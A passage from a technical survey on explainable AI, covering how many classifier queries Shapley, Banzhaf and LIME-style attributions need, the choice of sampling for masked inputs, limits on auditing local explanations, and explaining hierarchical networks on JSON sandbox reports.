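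*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), the paper that introduced BayesLIME, notes that the variance of a weight depends mainly on the number of queries and is similar for all features, so small contributions are no easier to measure than large ones. It also criticises LIME and KernelSHAP for giving no guidance on how many queries to make. It proposes measuring the surrogate's misfit in a small first batch, then calculating how many more queries would narrow the intervals around the weights to a width the user chooses. With 100,000 components, that width would have to be very small.

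A recent theorem seems to contradict the *d*² estimate. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove that a number of queries of order

(*d*/ε²) · log(1/δ)

keeps the total error below ε with probability 1 − δ, for Shapley and Banzhaf values alike. Total error here means the length of the vector of errors, the square root of the sum of their squares. For a fixed ε the bound is linear in *d*. But if *d* components have equal Shapley values of 1/*d*, the vector of true values has a length of only 1/√*d*. An estimate of all zeros would have a total error of just 0.1 for 100 components and 0.003 for 100,000. To do better than that, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/√*d*, which makes *d*/ε² proportional to *d*².

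Their formula for the expected error supplies the constants. Apart from a small correction, the mean squared error of one estimate is

*D* × (mean squared output) / *m*,

where *D* works out at 4 for the Banzhaf value and approaches π² ≈ 9.9 for the Shapley value as *d* grows. Suppose the outputs are +½ and −½. The typical error of a Shapley estimate then falls to 1/*d* after about 20,000 queries for 100 components, and after about 25 billion for 100,000. At 1,000 queries a second, the first takes 20 seconds and the second more than nine months.

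The reply is right about plain averaging, but several other methods need fewer queries. The formula contains the mean squared output, so making the outputs smaller without changing the Shapley values reduces the number of queries. Adalina does this by fitting a function whose Shapley values are all zero while it samples, and subtracting that function from the outputs. Regression saves more queries. If the score is exactly a weighted sum and the classifier reports it precisely enough, *d* + 1 queries determine every weight, however small. For 100,000 components, that is 100,001 queries instead of 25 billion.

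The linear bound for EAGLE also assumes a weighted sum, and the near-linear bound for Leverage SHAP weakens as the classifier departs from one. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves a similar near-linear bound for estimating Banzhaf values by regression. This bound is on the error relative to the true values, whereas the earlier bounds for sampling depend on the classifier's largest output. According to the paper, a known lower bound for regression means that only the logarithmic factor could be improved.

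The assumption that the values add up to 1 also holds only for Shapley values. In a majority vote of 101 equal components, each has a Shapley value of about 0.01 but a Banzhaf value of 0.08, which is the probability that the other 100 are tied. With *d* components, this probability shrinks as 1/√*d*, so the number of queries needed to resolve it grows only slightly faster than *d*.

### Naming a few relevant components

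Few people want to read 100,000 small numbers, and often a handful of components may account for the decision. If five components contribute equally to a total of 1, each contributes 0.2, and we can still distinguish them from the rest when the estimates are off by up to 0.05.

Identifying 5 components among 100,000 takes at least 77 yes/no queries. There are about 8.3 × 10^22 possible sets of 5, log₂ of that number is 76.1, and each answer at best halves the number of sets still possible. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) describes this minimum as folklore and adds that the chance of success falls exponentially with fewer queries, because *T* answers can distinguish at most 2^*T* sets. With 67 queries, the method would succeed at most once in about 560 attempts. The limit holds even if each query may depend on the earlier answers. It does not apply to queries that return a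 numerical score, which can convey more than one bit.

The title refers to a problem from the 1940s that shows how close to the minimum number of queries one can get. The US army was screening recruits for syphilis, which was rare, so most individual blood tests came back negative. Robert Dorfman proposed mixing samples from many recruits and testing the mixture. One negative result clears everyone whose sample is in the mixture. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the large theory that followed.

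A classifier can behave like such a blood test. Suppose it outputs 1 if any of five particular words is present in a text of 100,000 words. Removing one word at a time from the full text never changes the output, because at least four of the five words always remain. Querying half of the text is more informative. If the output is 1, that half contains a relevant word, and otherwise the other half does. Repeating this on the half with a relevant word isolates one of the five after 17 queries. Doing the same for the other four, each time leaving out the words already found, brings the total to 85, close to the minimum of 77.

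Random masks can also work here, but the number of queries needed depends on how many words they keep. A mask that keeps each word with a probability of 50% retains at least one of the five words 31 times out of 32, so the answer is nearly always 1 and conveys only 0.2 bits on average. Identifying the five words with such masks takes at least 380 queries. If the masks keep each word with a probability of 13%, the two answers are about equally likely, and the minimum falls back to 77 queries.

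These counts apply to a classifier that follows the "any of five" rule exactly. One that averages over its whole input could miss a single relevant word among 50,000 others, just as a pooled blood test may miss a little infected blood in a large mixture.

### Masks as a noisy channel

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, extend the counting argument to numerical outputs. They treat an explanation as a message sent over a noisy line, with each masked input as one use of the line. The message is the set of *k* components that have nonzero weights, and it contains

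log₂ C(*d*, *k*) ≈ *k* log₂(*d*/*k*) bits

when *k* is much smaller than *d*. They assume that the output for a mask is the sum of the weights of the kept components plus random noise from a normal distribution. One query with a given mask then supplies

½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits.

The signal variance is how much the noiseless output for that mask would vary across the possible explanations. A query supplies half a bit if the signal and noise variances are equal, and 3.3 bits if the signal variance is 100 times the noise variance. The capacity *C* is the most information a query can supply on average with the best choice of masks, so identifying the set takes at least about *k* log₂(*d*/*k*)/*C* queries. At half a bit per query, finding 5 components among 100,000 takes at least 153 queries. If every component may have a nonzero weight and the user wants all the weights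 to a fixed precision, the minimum grows in proportion to *d* instead.

Their main theorem adapts a result from coding theory called a strong converse. If a message requires more bits per query than the capacity, the probability of identifying the exact set tends to zero as the message and the number of queries grow together. This holds for every way of choosing masks and analysing the outputs. They also claim, in a companion theorem, that below capacity an optimal method's probability of error tends to zero.

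That optimal method tries every possible set of *k* components, fits the weights of each by least squares, and keeps the set with the best fit. For 5 components among 100,000, this means about 10^23 regressions, which is too much computation even though the number of queries is feasible. Practical methods fit all the weights at once. The original LIME uses the Lasso for this, and KernelSHAP uses least squares.

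Karakaya and Ercetin compared the optimal method, the Lasso and least squares on an artificial problem with 12 components, 2 of them relevant. The weights came from a standard normal distribution and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The optimal method went from failure to success close to the predicted threshold. The Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. The problem is too small to show how this gap grows. There are only 66 possible pairs, so identifying the relevant one takes about six bits of information, and *k* log₂(*d*/*k*) comes to about five queries. Removing each component in turn would take 13 queries.

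#### The finest workable resolution

The theorem implies that, for a fixed number of queries, identification fails once *d* exceeds some limit. Karakaya and Ercetin use this to explain why cutting an image into smaller regions often makes its explanation worse. They drew a rectangle around the face in a photograph of an astronaut and used an artificial black box that adds up the brightness inside the rectangle, plus noise. With 800 queries, an explanation based on 60 regions located the face, but one based on about 10,000 pixels did not. With 300 queries, the explanation got worse rapidly as the number of regions rose from about 150 to 300.

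That limit doesn't follow from the theorem if *k* stays fixed. At half a bit per query, 300 queries supply 150 bits, enough to identify 5 components among nearly three billion. The test used ridge regression, which has more weights to estimate than outputs to learn from once there are more than 300 regions. However, cutting the picture more finely divides a face into more than five regions. If the face covers a tenth of the picture, identifying the relevant regions takes about 0.47 bits per region in the picture, so 150 bits are enough for a picture of about 320 regions.

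Even this limit depends on treating every set of regions as equally plausible. The true answer was a rectangle, and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains only about 25 million rectangles, so 25 bits are enough to identify one. A method that assumes relevant pixels lie together could therefore succeed with individual pixels, where the general limit rules out success.

#### What the noise stands for

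Most classifiers return the same output whenever they receive the same input, so they have no random noise. Without noise, the capacity in the formula is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. Karakaya and Ercetin deal with this by letting the noise also represent the part of the output that a weighted sum misses. They justify using a normal distribution for this noise on the grounds that it gives the lowest capacity for a given amount of misfit. That is a cautious choice for showing that identification is possible, but it can't be used to show that identification is impossible, because the real capacity may be higher.

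The misfit is systematic. For the spam filter with *free*, *prize* and *lottery*, a formula that includes products of words reproduces every output exactly. In another of their tests, Karakaya and Ercetin removed the noise and added products of pairs of components to the output. When the products were strong, both ridge regression and the Lasso kept making errors, because neither can represent a product. The test therefore shows the limits of fitting a weighted sum. A method that models interactions might recover the same set from the same queries.

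The threshold in the small experiment also underestimates how many queries are needed. At that threshold, the outputs contain as many bits about the explanation as it takes to identify the set of components, but some of those bits describe the sizes of the weights instead of which components have them.

The scale *k* log(*d*/*k*) is therefore a useful guide to the number of queries needed when a few components contribute separately and the output is noisy. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier that returns a precise score.

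### When components only work together

Sparsity doesn't help if none of the sampled masks reveals the effect of the relevant components. Suppose a classifier with 100 components outputs 1 only if 20 particular ones are all present. A mask that keeps each component with probability one half has about a one in a million (2^-20) chance of keeping all 20. In 1,000 queries, the chance of getting any output of 1 is about 0.1%. If all the outputs are 0, LIME gives every component a weight of zero, as it would if the classifier needed a different 20.

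The error bound for averages still holds. Each of the 20 components has a Banzhaf value of 2^−19, about 0.000002, so an estimate of zero is well within 0.05 of the truth. The estimate is accurate, but the average itself barely reflects what the classifier does. Each output supplies about 0.00002 bits of information, and identifying the 20 components takes 69 bits, so coin-toss masks would need at least 3.4 million queries. Blanc and colleagues use a rule of this form to prove their exponential bound for random examples. Until an example with output 1 appears, the examples look the same for nearly every possible choice of the *k* required components.

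Removing one component at a time from the full instance identifies the 20 required components in 100 queries, because the output drops to 0 exactly when one of them is removed. The same method gave all three words of the spam message a contribution of zero.

Starting from the full instance makes the difference here, and random masks also work if they stay close enough to it. If each component is kept with a probability of 97%, all 20 required components survive about half the time, so each output gives nearly one bit of information. The problem is then the blood test in reverse, where the pool is the set of removed components and a drop to 0 means that it contains at least one required component. With 100,000 components, repeatedly halving the pool finds all 20 in about 340 queries, whereas removing components one at a time takes 100,000. The right probability depends on the number of required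 components, which the user doesn't know at first, but a search over probabilities can find the right one, as in the certification algorithm of Blanc and colleagues.

Leverage SHAP makes every mask size equally likely, so its masks cover a range of densities without any search. About one mask in 26 keeps all 20 required components. The Shapley value also reflects the joint requirement, giving each of the 20 components 0.05. For three classifiers with 100 components, the table shows how often each of three ways of choosing masks produces the less common of the two labels.

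| The classifier outputs 1 if | Coin tosses | All sizes equally likely | Full instance minus one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 particular components are all present | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 5 |
| any of 20 particular components is present | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 26 | never |
| at least 50 of the 100 are present | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2 | never |

The three classifiers need different numbers of queries even though each has the same 2^100 masks. The number needed depends on how large the contributions are compared with the variation in the output, how many components matter, and whether they act separately or only together. It also depends on how often the sampling design produces masks that change the output, and a design that suits one classifier can be useless for another.

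For some classifiers, no design works. One example is a filter that flags a text only if ten particular words are present and ten others are absent. A text of 100,000 words that contains all twenty passes. Any one of the ten words that must be absent is a complete explanation, because the filter never flags a text that contains it. But until an altered text is flagged, all the answers are the same and don't reveal which words these are. If the pattern is random, each query has one chance in 2^20 of matching it. Blanc and colleagues' bound implies that a method with 100,000 queries would find an explanation of at most 20 words less than 10% of the time. Each further word in the pattern doubles the number of queries needed, so the exponential argument is correct for classifiers like this one.

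## Unrealistic perturbed inputs and very small neighbourhoods

More queries make the average over perturbed inputs more precise, but the average may still be uninformative if those inputs are unlike anything the classifier receives in practice. If a method gives a 19-year-old loan applicant someone else's employment history, the result may be a teenager with thirty years in the same job. The classifier still returns a score for this person, although its training data contained nobody similar. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees of machine learning don't cover perturbed inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

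### Three kinds of replacement

Let x_S be the features a mask keeps. There are three common ways to fill in the others and obtain v(S), the classifier's output for that mask:

- A fixed baseline puts the same reference values, such as zeros or grey pixels, in every gap.
- Independent sampling takes the missing values from a randomly chosen real example, whatever the kept features are, and averages the output over many such draws. The missing values fit each other, since they come from one example, but they may not fit the kept ones.
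- Conditional sampling also averages over draws, but takes the missing values only from examples that agree with the instance on x_S.

The literature calls the second kind "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the third "observational" or "on-manifold".

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a two-feature example to show that the choice changes the attribution. In a concrete version of it, a lender's classifier approves everyone who has a job and ignores whether they have a payslip. Half of all applicants have both and half have neither. The Shapley values for an approved applicant are as follows.

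| Replacement | v(none) | v(job) | v(payslip) | v(both) | Value of job | Value of payslip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: no job, no payslip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The difference comes from v(payslip). Conditional sampling considers only applicants who have a payslip. They all have jobs, so the average output is 1. Adding the payslip first therefore raises the average output from 1/2 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so the average of these two changes is 1/4. Independent sampling combines the payslip with a random applicant's job status, so half of its inputs describe people with a payslip and no job, who don't exist.

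With the fixed baseline, the attribution depends on the choice of reference applicant. If that applicant also has a job and a payslip, all four outputs are 1 and both features get a value of 0.

### The case for independent sampling

Janzing and colleagues object that conditional sampling gives credit to a feature the classifier never uses. This doesn't violate the null-player property of Shapley values, because that property concerns the value function v, which depends on the payslip under conditional sampling. But the user asked about the classifier, which doesn't depend on the payslip.

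Their argument for independent sampling is causal. They distinguish an applicant's real attributes from the numbers someone enters into the program. In the real world, having a job may cause a person to have a payslip, but inside the program the only causal relation that matters is that the inputs determine the output. One can therefore set one input to a chosen value without changing the others. The expected output after this intervention is the average that independent sampling computes, so calculating it does not require knowing how the attributes affect each other in the world.

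This reverses the usual account of the SHAP software. Lundberg and Lee defined their values by conditional averages and treated independent sampling as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider independent sampling the right definition, and they wrote partly to dissuade others from trying to improve it.

### The case for conditional sampling

Suppose a second lender's classifier reads only the payslip but makes the same decision as the first classifier about every real applicant. Independent sampling gives the two classifiers opposite explanations, with values of 1/2 and 0 for the first and 0 and 1/2 for the second. Conditional sampling gives 1/4 and 1/4 for both. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that conditional sampling always gives the same explanations for models that agree on every input that can occur,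 because it evaluates them only on those inputs. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) discusses how explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can also be made misleading.

Frye and colleagues also tested both kinds of sampling on artificial data. Each example had 20 features, and in 99% of the examples all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden digit, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite digit. A standard outlier detector classified all the examples correctly. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. With independent sampling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the noise was lowest and two thirds when it was highest. Conditional sampling had a much lower error rate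 at every noise level.

The errors arise because independent sampling creates new outliers. If the instance's readings are all 0 and the random example's are all 1, any mixture of the two breaks the correlation that the detector checks. The detector then reports an outlier even when the mask has removed all five features responsible.

However, the test defines a correct explanation by how the data were generated, so independent sampling may still have accurately described the detector's behaviour on the mixed inputs. But it explains poorly why this example is unusual, which is presumably what the user of an outlier detector wants to know.

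Another of their experiments shows more clearly what conditional values measure. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of these forests. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data. Conditional values thus indicate how useful each feature is for predicting the outcome, provided the model is good. They are more informative about the data than about which inputs this particular model uses.

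In the lending example, an applicant who wants to know which entry on the form to correct needs the independent values, because changing the payslip entry would not affect the first classifier. Someone investigating whether decisions track a sensitive attribute through other features will find the conditional values more useful. Neither set can replace the other, and the disagreement is largely about which of these questions an explanation should answer.

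*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option that accounts for how changing one feature may change another. If having a job causes people to have a payslip, but not the reverse, the first classifier gets the values 1/2 and 0, as with independent sampling. For the second classifier, the job affects the decision indirectly, through the payslip, so both features get 1/4. The method can separate such indirect effects from direct ones, but it needs causal knowledge that querying the classifier can't supply. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) still examines the choice between conditional and marginal values.

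### What conditional sampling costs

Conditional sampling doesn't necessarily take more queries than independent sampling, since both average over several draws for each mask, but its draws are harder to obtain. If a mask keeps 20 yes/no features that are independent and evenly split, only about one real example in a million matches the instance on all of them. Correlations make matches more common, but a continuous feature such as income may have no exact match.

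In the drug experiment, Frye and colleagues could sample directly from the data because it had only ten yes/no features. For larger inputs they propose two methods. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing features given any subset of kept ones. The other trains a model to predict v(S) directly, which they describe as more stable but less flexible. Both methods make the explanation depend on a second learned model, whose errors affect the attribution even with unlimited queries.

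Exact calculation can rarely replace sampling. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that computing the probability of an unchanged decision is NP-hard even when the classifier and the model of the data are both naive Bayes models, which treat features as independent within each class. Sampling still works as long as the model of the data can generate the samples.

### Ruling out impossible inputs

A less demanding remedy is to state which combinations are impossible and avoid querying them. In Shrotri and colleagues' method, CLIME, the user writes these rules as logical formulas. A sampler draws perturbed inputs almost uniformly from those that satisfy the formulas, and CLIME fits a weighted sum to the outputs, as LIME does. A rule can also require each mask to keep at least a set number of words or image regions, which excludes nearly empty inputs.

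They tested CLIME on random forests that predict whether a bank's client will open a term deposit. One rule was that a client has no earlier contact with the bank exactly when the time since the last contact is undefined and the outcome of that contact is unknown. Another was that students are unmarried and under 35. The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of perturbed inputs on which the surrogate and the forest gave the same label, averaged over ten forests and 100 explanations per forest.

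| Perturbed inputs | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| No rules | 0.90 |
| Consistency rules | 0.89 |
| Consistency rules, only clients with no earlier contact | 0.98 |

The consistency rules alone didn't improve faithfulness. They changed which inputs the surrogate had to match, and in one example they changed two of the five features in the explanation. The last row has a higher score partly because the surrogate covers a smaller, more uniform group. Without the rules, explanations for clients with no earlier contact often listed the number of earlier contacts, the time since the last one and its outcome, although all three are fixed for this group. With the rules, these features never appeared.

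Such rules exclude impossible inputs but allow improbable ones. Uniform sampling is as likely to draw a rare combination that satisfies the rules as a common one, so the perturbed inputs can still differ greatly from real data.

### How much real data a local explanation covers

Even when every perturbed input is realistic, a local explanation may hold only for a region that contains almost no real data. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how this affects people who want to check explanations from a provider they don't trust, such as rejected job applicants who could pool the decisions and explanations they received from a company.

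They define a local explanation of a classifier f at x as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region containing x and g_x is a simple classifier meant to imitate f inside it. An anchor for a table of numbers fits this definition directly, with a box as the region and a constant label as the simple classifier. Explanations based on gradients implicitly use a small ball and a linear classifier, and LIME is similar. Two quantities describe such an explanation:

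- The local loss is the share of the real data in R_x on which g_x and f disagree.
- The local mass is the share of all real data that falls in R_x.

If the region contains only x, the local loss is zero, but the explanation gives no information beyond the decision itself. Expanding the region to include every possible input would require g_x to replace f entirely.

Local mass can shrink quickly as the number of features grows. If a region restricts each of 20 independent features to half of its usual distribution, the region's local mass is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. An anchor that restricts only two of them in this way has a local mass of 1/4.

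#### The auditing theorems

The auditor receives *n* random data points, the classifier's decision on each, and the explanation of each decision. The auditor must estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses. The auditor can test an explanation only by finding other data points in its region and comparing their labels with the explanation's predictions.

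Let λ be the smallest local mass of any explanation. Estimating the local loss of one explanation to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 points in its region, so it requires about 740/λ data points in total. That is 74,000 points if λ is 1%, and 740 million if λ is one in a million.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can succeed with a number of points of order

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

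ignoring logarithms. Here ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated share, and ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold. Their auditor divides the data into two parts and uses the second to test the explanations of the first.

Their lower bound shows that no auditor can do much better in the worst case. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances, which must both be below 1/48. For any auditor and nearly any continuous data distribution, there are a classifier and an explainer for which the auditor fails with probability at least 1/3 if it has at most

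c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

points, where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small tolerances, this is roughly inversely proportional to λ.

An auditor could try to combine weak evidence from many regions instead, but this can fail when each region contains few test points. Suppose that in one case half of the explanations have a local loss of 20% and the other half have none, while in a second case all of them have a local loss of 10%. If an explanation fails when its local loss exceeds 15%, half fail in the first case and none in the second. But an auditor with one test point per region would see a 10% error rate in both cases. Two points per region would distinguish them, because explanations are wrong at both points more often in the first case. The proof constructs harder pairs of cases, which an auditor can't tell apart until some region contains many points.

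The difficulty therefore depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. If the regions are separate and have equal mass, as they roughly do in the proof, estimating the average local loss takes far fewer points than estimating the share of local losses above a threshold. Among *n* points there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and a share λ of them lie in the same region, so the number of points required grows only as 1/√λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose the share above a threshold because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

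#### Three spheres

They construct a simple classification problem in *d* dimensions, with *d* at least 5, to show how small local mass can become. The data lie on three concentric spheres with almost the same radius. The classifier outputs +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. For *d* = 20, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than a millionth of the radius, and the gap between the inner and middle spheres is even smaller.

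A linear classifier divides space with a flat boundary. In nearly every direction from the centre, the three spheres are so close together that all three points lie on the same side of that boundary and get the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them. The boundary can separate the points only where it passes through a gap between the spheres, and this happens only in a small area because the spheres curve away from the boundary.

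Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg state that, for any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation in a ball has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−*d*), which is below one in a billion for *d* = 20. One step in the proof applies an inequality in the wrong direction, and correcting only that step gives a limit of about 1% for *d* = 20. The stated limit still looks plausible, because a flat boundary also fails on areas much smaller than 1% of the spheres.

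The example is artificial, since few useful classifiers reverse their decision twice within a millionth of the input's size. For real images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that local mass must be tiny because an explanation that highlights particular pixels would apply to almost no other photograph. The argument is reasonable, but they don't measure the local mass. They also accept that anchors can be useful and auditable for tables with few features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that theoretical guarantees for local explanation methods exist only for simple decision functions.

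#### Who the limit applies to

The theorems limit an auditor who sees only data points and their explanations. An explainer that can query the classifier on synthetic inputs avoids this limit because it can generate as many points in the region as it needs. The same number of points, about 740, is enough to estimate the surrogate's error there, however small the local mass is. But this is the error on synthetic inputs, and estimating the error on real ones would require a model of the data that can generate realistic inputs within the region.

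An auditor who can choose queries may also need very few of them. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a linear classifier uses a particular feature. For each query, the provider returns the label and the nearest input with a different label. The line between the two inputs is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so the classifier uses the feature exactly when its value differs between them, and one query is enough. This assumes a linear classifier and truthful answers, whereas Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor has to allow for invented explanations.

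The auditing theorems don't cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a local classifier to test. An auditor who knows the average output can check that an applicant's values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and that average. Many false attributions would pass this check, since moving credit from one feature to another leaves the total unchanged.

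## Nested data and hierarchical networks

Every row of a table has the same columns, so a classifier for tables takes a fixed number of values. Many records that computers exchange are less regular. A log entry may contain a list of processes, each with its own list of files, and the next entry may have ten times as many of both. Formats such as JSON and XML store such records as nested text. Hierarchical multiple-instance learning (HMIL) trains a neural network on these records without first flattening them into a table. In ordinary multiple-instance learning, each labelled example is a "bag" of several items, and HMIL allows those items to be bags themselves.

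In nested data, removing a component also removes everything inside it. This makes masks that keep or remove each component by coin toss much less useful, but it sometimes lets a method rule out thousands of components with a single query.

### From a JSON record to a score

A sandbox runs a suspicious program in isolation and records what it does. An invented and very short report might look like this:

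```
{
  "size_kb": 412,
  "processes": [
    { "name": "setup",
      "writes": [ {"path": "temp/log",    "bytes": 90},
                  {"path": "startup/run", "bytes": 12} ],
      "contacts": ["host-a"] },
    { "name": "viewer",
      "writes": [],
      "contacts": ["host-b"] }
  ]
}
```

Curly brackets enclose a dictionary, which pairs names with values, and square brackets enclose a list. The report is a tree with 19 nodes: five dictionaries, five lists and nine leaves that hold a number or a string. *Tree edit distance for hierarchical data compatible with HMIL paradigm* (2022) compares JSON with the nodes of an HMIL network. A dictionary corresponds to a product node, which joins entries of different kinds, and a list corresponds to a bag node, which collects items of one kind. Unlike JSON lists, bags have no order, so the network can't use the order of the file writes unless a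 value such as a timestamp records it.

The schema describes what all the records have in common. Here, every process has a name, a list of writes and a list of contacts, but the lists can vary in length. *Mapping the Internet* (2021), which presents HMill, a software framework for such networks, describes the usual steps: collecting the documents, deducing the schema from them (software can do this automatically), building a network with the same shape, and training the whole network at once.

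The network computes an embedding for each node, working from the leaves to the root:

1. It turns each leaf into a vector. A number needs little preparation, while a string needs an encoding, such as counts of short letter sequences.
2. For a dictionary, it joins the vectors of the entries and passes the result through a layer of its own.
3. For a list, it applies the same sub-network to every item and then combines the resulting vectors into one, for example by taking their average or maximum.
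4. At the root, a final layer turns the last vector into a score for each class.

The third step lets one network handle lists of any length, because the combined vector has the same size however many items the list contains. *Malicious Internet Entity Detection Using Local Graph Inference* (2024) defines the permitted inputs in the same recursive way, building from leaves through bags and tuples. It adds that the whole network is differentiable, as end-to-end training requires, if all its parts are.

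Real records have gaps: empty lists, missing dictionary entries and missing leaf values. The network learns stand-in vectors for these gaps along with its other parameters. An explanation method can reuse the stand-ins as replacements instead of making up a value, such as a grey pixel, or borrowing one from another record. However, the quality of the stand-ins depends on the training data. If every training record had a list of processes, the stand-in for a missing list was never trained and still has its arbitrary starting value.

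Suppose a trained network flags a report as malicious if any process both writes to the startup folder and contacts a host. For each process, the network scores each condition 1 if it is met and 0 if not, then multiplies the two scores. It then takes the maximum product over all processes. The process *setup* meets both conditions and gets 1 × 1 = 1, while *viewer* only contacts a host and gets 0 × 1 = 0. The maximum is 1, so the network flags the report. If a stand-in replaces part of the report, the network counts it as 0.

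### How many subtrees there are

A node can appear in a perturbed record only if its parent does, so the possible perturbed records are the subtrees that contain the root. A leaf or empty list has a count of 1, and every other node's count is the product of (1 + the child's count) over its children. Each write entry has a count of 2 × 2 = 4, *setup* has 156, *viewer* has 12, and the root has 4,084, which is the number of possible records. Eighteen unrelated components would have 2^18 = 262,144 masks, so nesting rules out most combinations.

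How much nesting helps depends on the shape of the tree. A chain of *n* nodes below the root has only *n* + 1 subtrees, but a list of *n* leaves has 2^*n*, and real reports contain long lists. According to Pevný and colleagues, a sandbox report on an executable file can exceed 50 million nodes. Reports also vary in length, so a number of queries that is ample for one may be far too small for another.

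The count is much smaller if each component is a complete branch, meaning a node and everything below it. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) uses this idea for graph neural networks, which compute each node's embedding from its neighbours. A graph with *N* nodes has *N* full subtrees of a given depth, one starting at each node, whereas the number of subgraphs can grow exponentially. The method searches for patterns across a whole dataset, where searching all subgraphs would be especially slow. It represents each subtree by its root's embedding, and running the network once per graph produces all the embeddings it needs. Someone who can only query the network can't read those embeddings.

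### Coin tosses on a tree

The simplest way to sample subtrees is to toss a coin for each node and always keep the root. A node five levels down then survives only if it and its four ancestors below the root all win their tosses, which happens in one draw out of 32. These figures are arithmetic on the sampling rule, not measurements:

| Level below the root | Chance of appearing in a draw | Expected appearances in 200 draws |
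|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 50 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 25 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.2 |

To estimate the Banzhaf value of a node at level 5, one would compare the average output over the roughly six draws that contain the node with the average over the other 194. An average of six yes/no outputs can have a standard error as high as 0.2.

The sandbox report is an even worse case, because the network flags it only if it contains both the path *startup/run* and the contact *host-a*. Seven nodes below the root must be kept, which happens in one draw out of 128. In about a fifth of runs of 200 draws, the network would never flag the report, and every node would get a value of zero.

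If each node were kept with a probability of 87%, a level-5 node would appear in half of the 200 draws, but a level-1 node would be absent from only 26, so no single probability suits all levels. Sampling only the leaves, and removing an inner node when nothing remains below it, gives every leaf the same chance of appearing. However, it brings back the problem of estimating a very large number of mostly tiny contributions.

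### Searching for a small subtree

Pevný and colleagues explain a classification with a minimal subtree that the network still assigns to the original class when stand-ins replace the rest of the tree. This applies the deletion test for a sufficient subset to trees, and it avoids estimating a value for every node of the full tree at once.

Their methods start by ranking the nodes, and they compare several ways to do this. One estimates Banzhaf values from random subsets. Another treats the presence of a node as a number that can vary between 0 and 1, and ranks nodes by how fast the score changes with it. Computing this gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, but it requires access to the internals. A third uses GNNExplainer, a method for graph neural networks that learns a soft mask by gradient descent, balancing the aims of keeping the mask small and the prediction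 unchanged.

The search then adds nodes in ranked order until the network returns the original class. Because the ranking is imperfect, some of these nodes may be unnecessary. A clean-up step called random removal deletes the chosen nodes one at a time in random order and restores a node only if the class changes without it.

The search can treat the tree in three ways. A flat search puts all the nodes into one ranked list, and a leaf search ranks only the leaves. A level-by-level search starts with the root's children, each with its whole branch intact, and discards the ones it doesn't need. It then moves to the children of the survivors. On the sandbox report it would proceed as follows:

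| Level | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *size_kb*, *processes* | *processes* |
| 2 | *setup*, *viewer* | *setup* |
| 3 | *name*, *writes*, *contacts* | *writes*, *contacts* |
| 4 | first write, second write, *host-a* | second write, *host-a* |
| 5 | *path*, *bytes* | *path* |

The result has two leaves, the path *startup/run* and the contact *host-a*. Even trying every combination at every level takes 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 28 queries, compared with 4,084 subtrees. Once the search drops *viewer*, it does not test the four nodes below it.

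Working level by level also corrects the sampling. At each level, whether a candidate's ancestors are included is already settled, so including each candidate with probability one half puts it in about 100 of 200 samples, however deep it is.

Pevný and colleagues tested these combinations on synthetic problems in which they had planted the concept that determined the class. The problems covered three domains and seven types of concept, with 20 datasets of each kind. Because they knew how few leaves were enough, they could count the excess leaves in each explanation. This count is less informative if a trained network has found another regularity that separates the classes equally well. They report better explanations than those from the method adapted from graph neural networks, and a speed-up of an order of magnitude over it.

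### Malware reports

The harder test used a classifier of real sandbox reports, which averaged about 99,000 nodes each. The table gives averages per explanation, and the time per query is the average time divided by the average number of queries.

| Method | Queries | Time | Time per query | Leaves in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level by level, Banzhaf ranking | 595 | 101 s | 0.17 s | 1.33 |
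| Level by level, gradient ranking | 2,686 | 38 s | 0.014 s | 1.56 |
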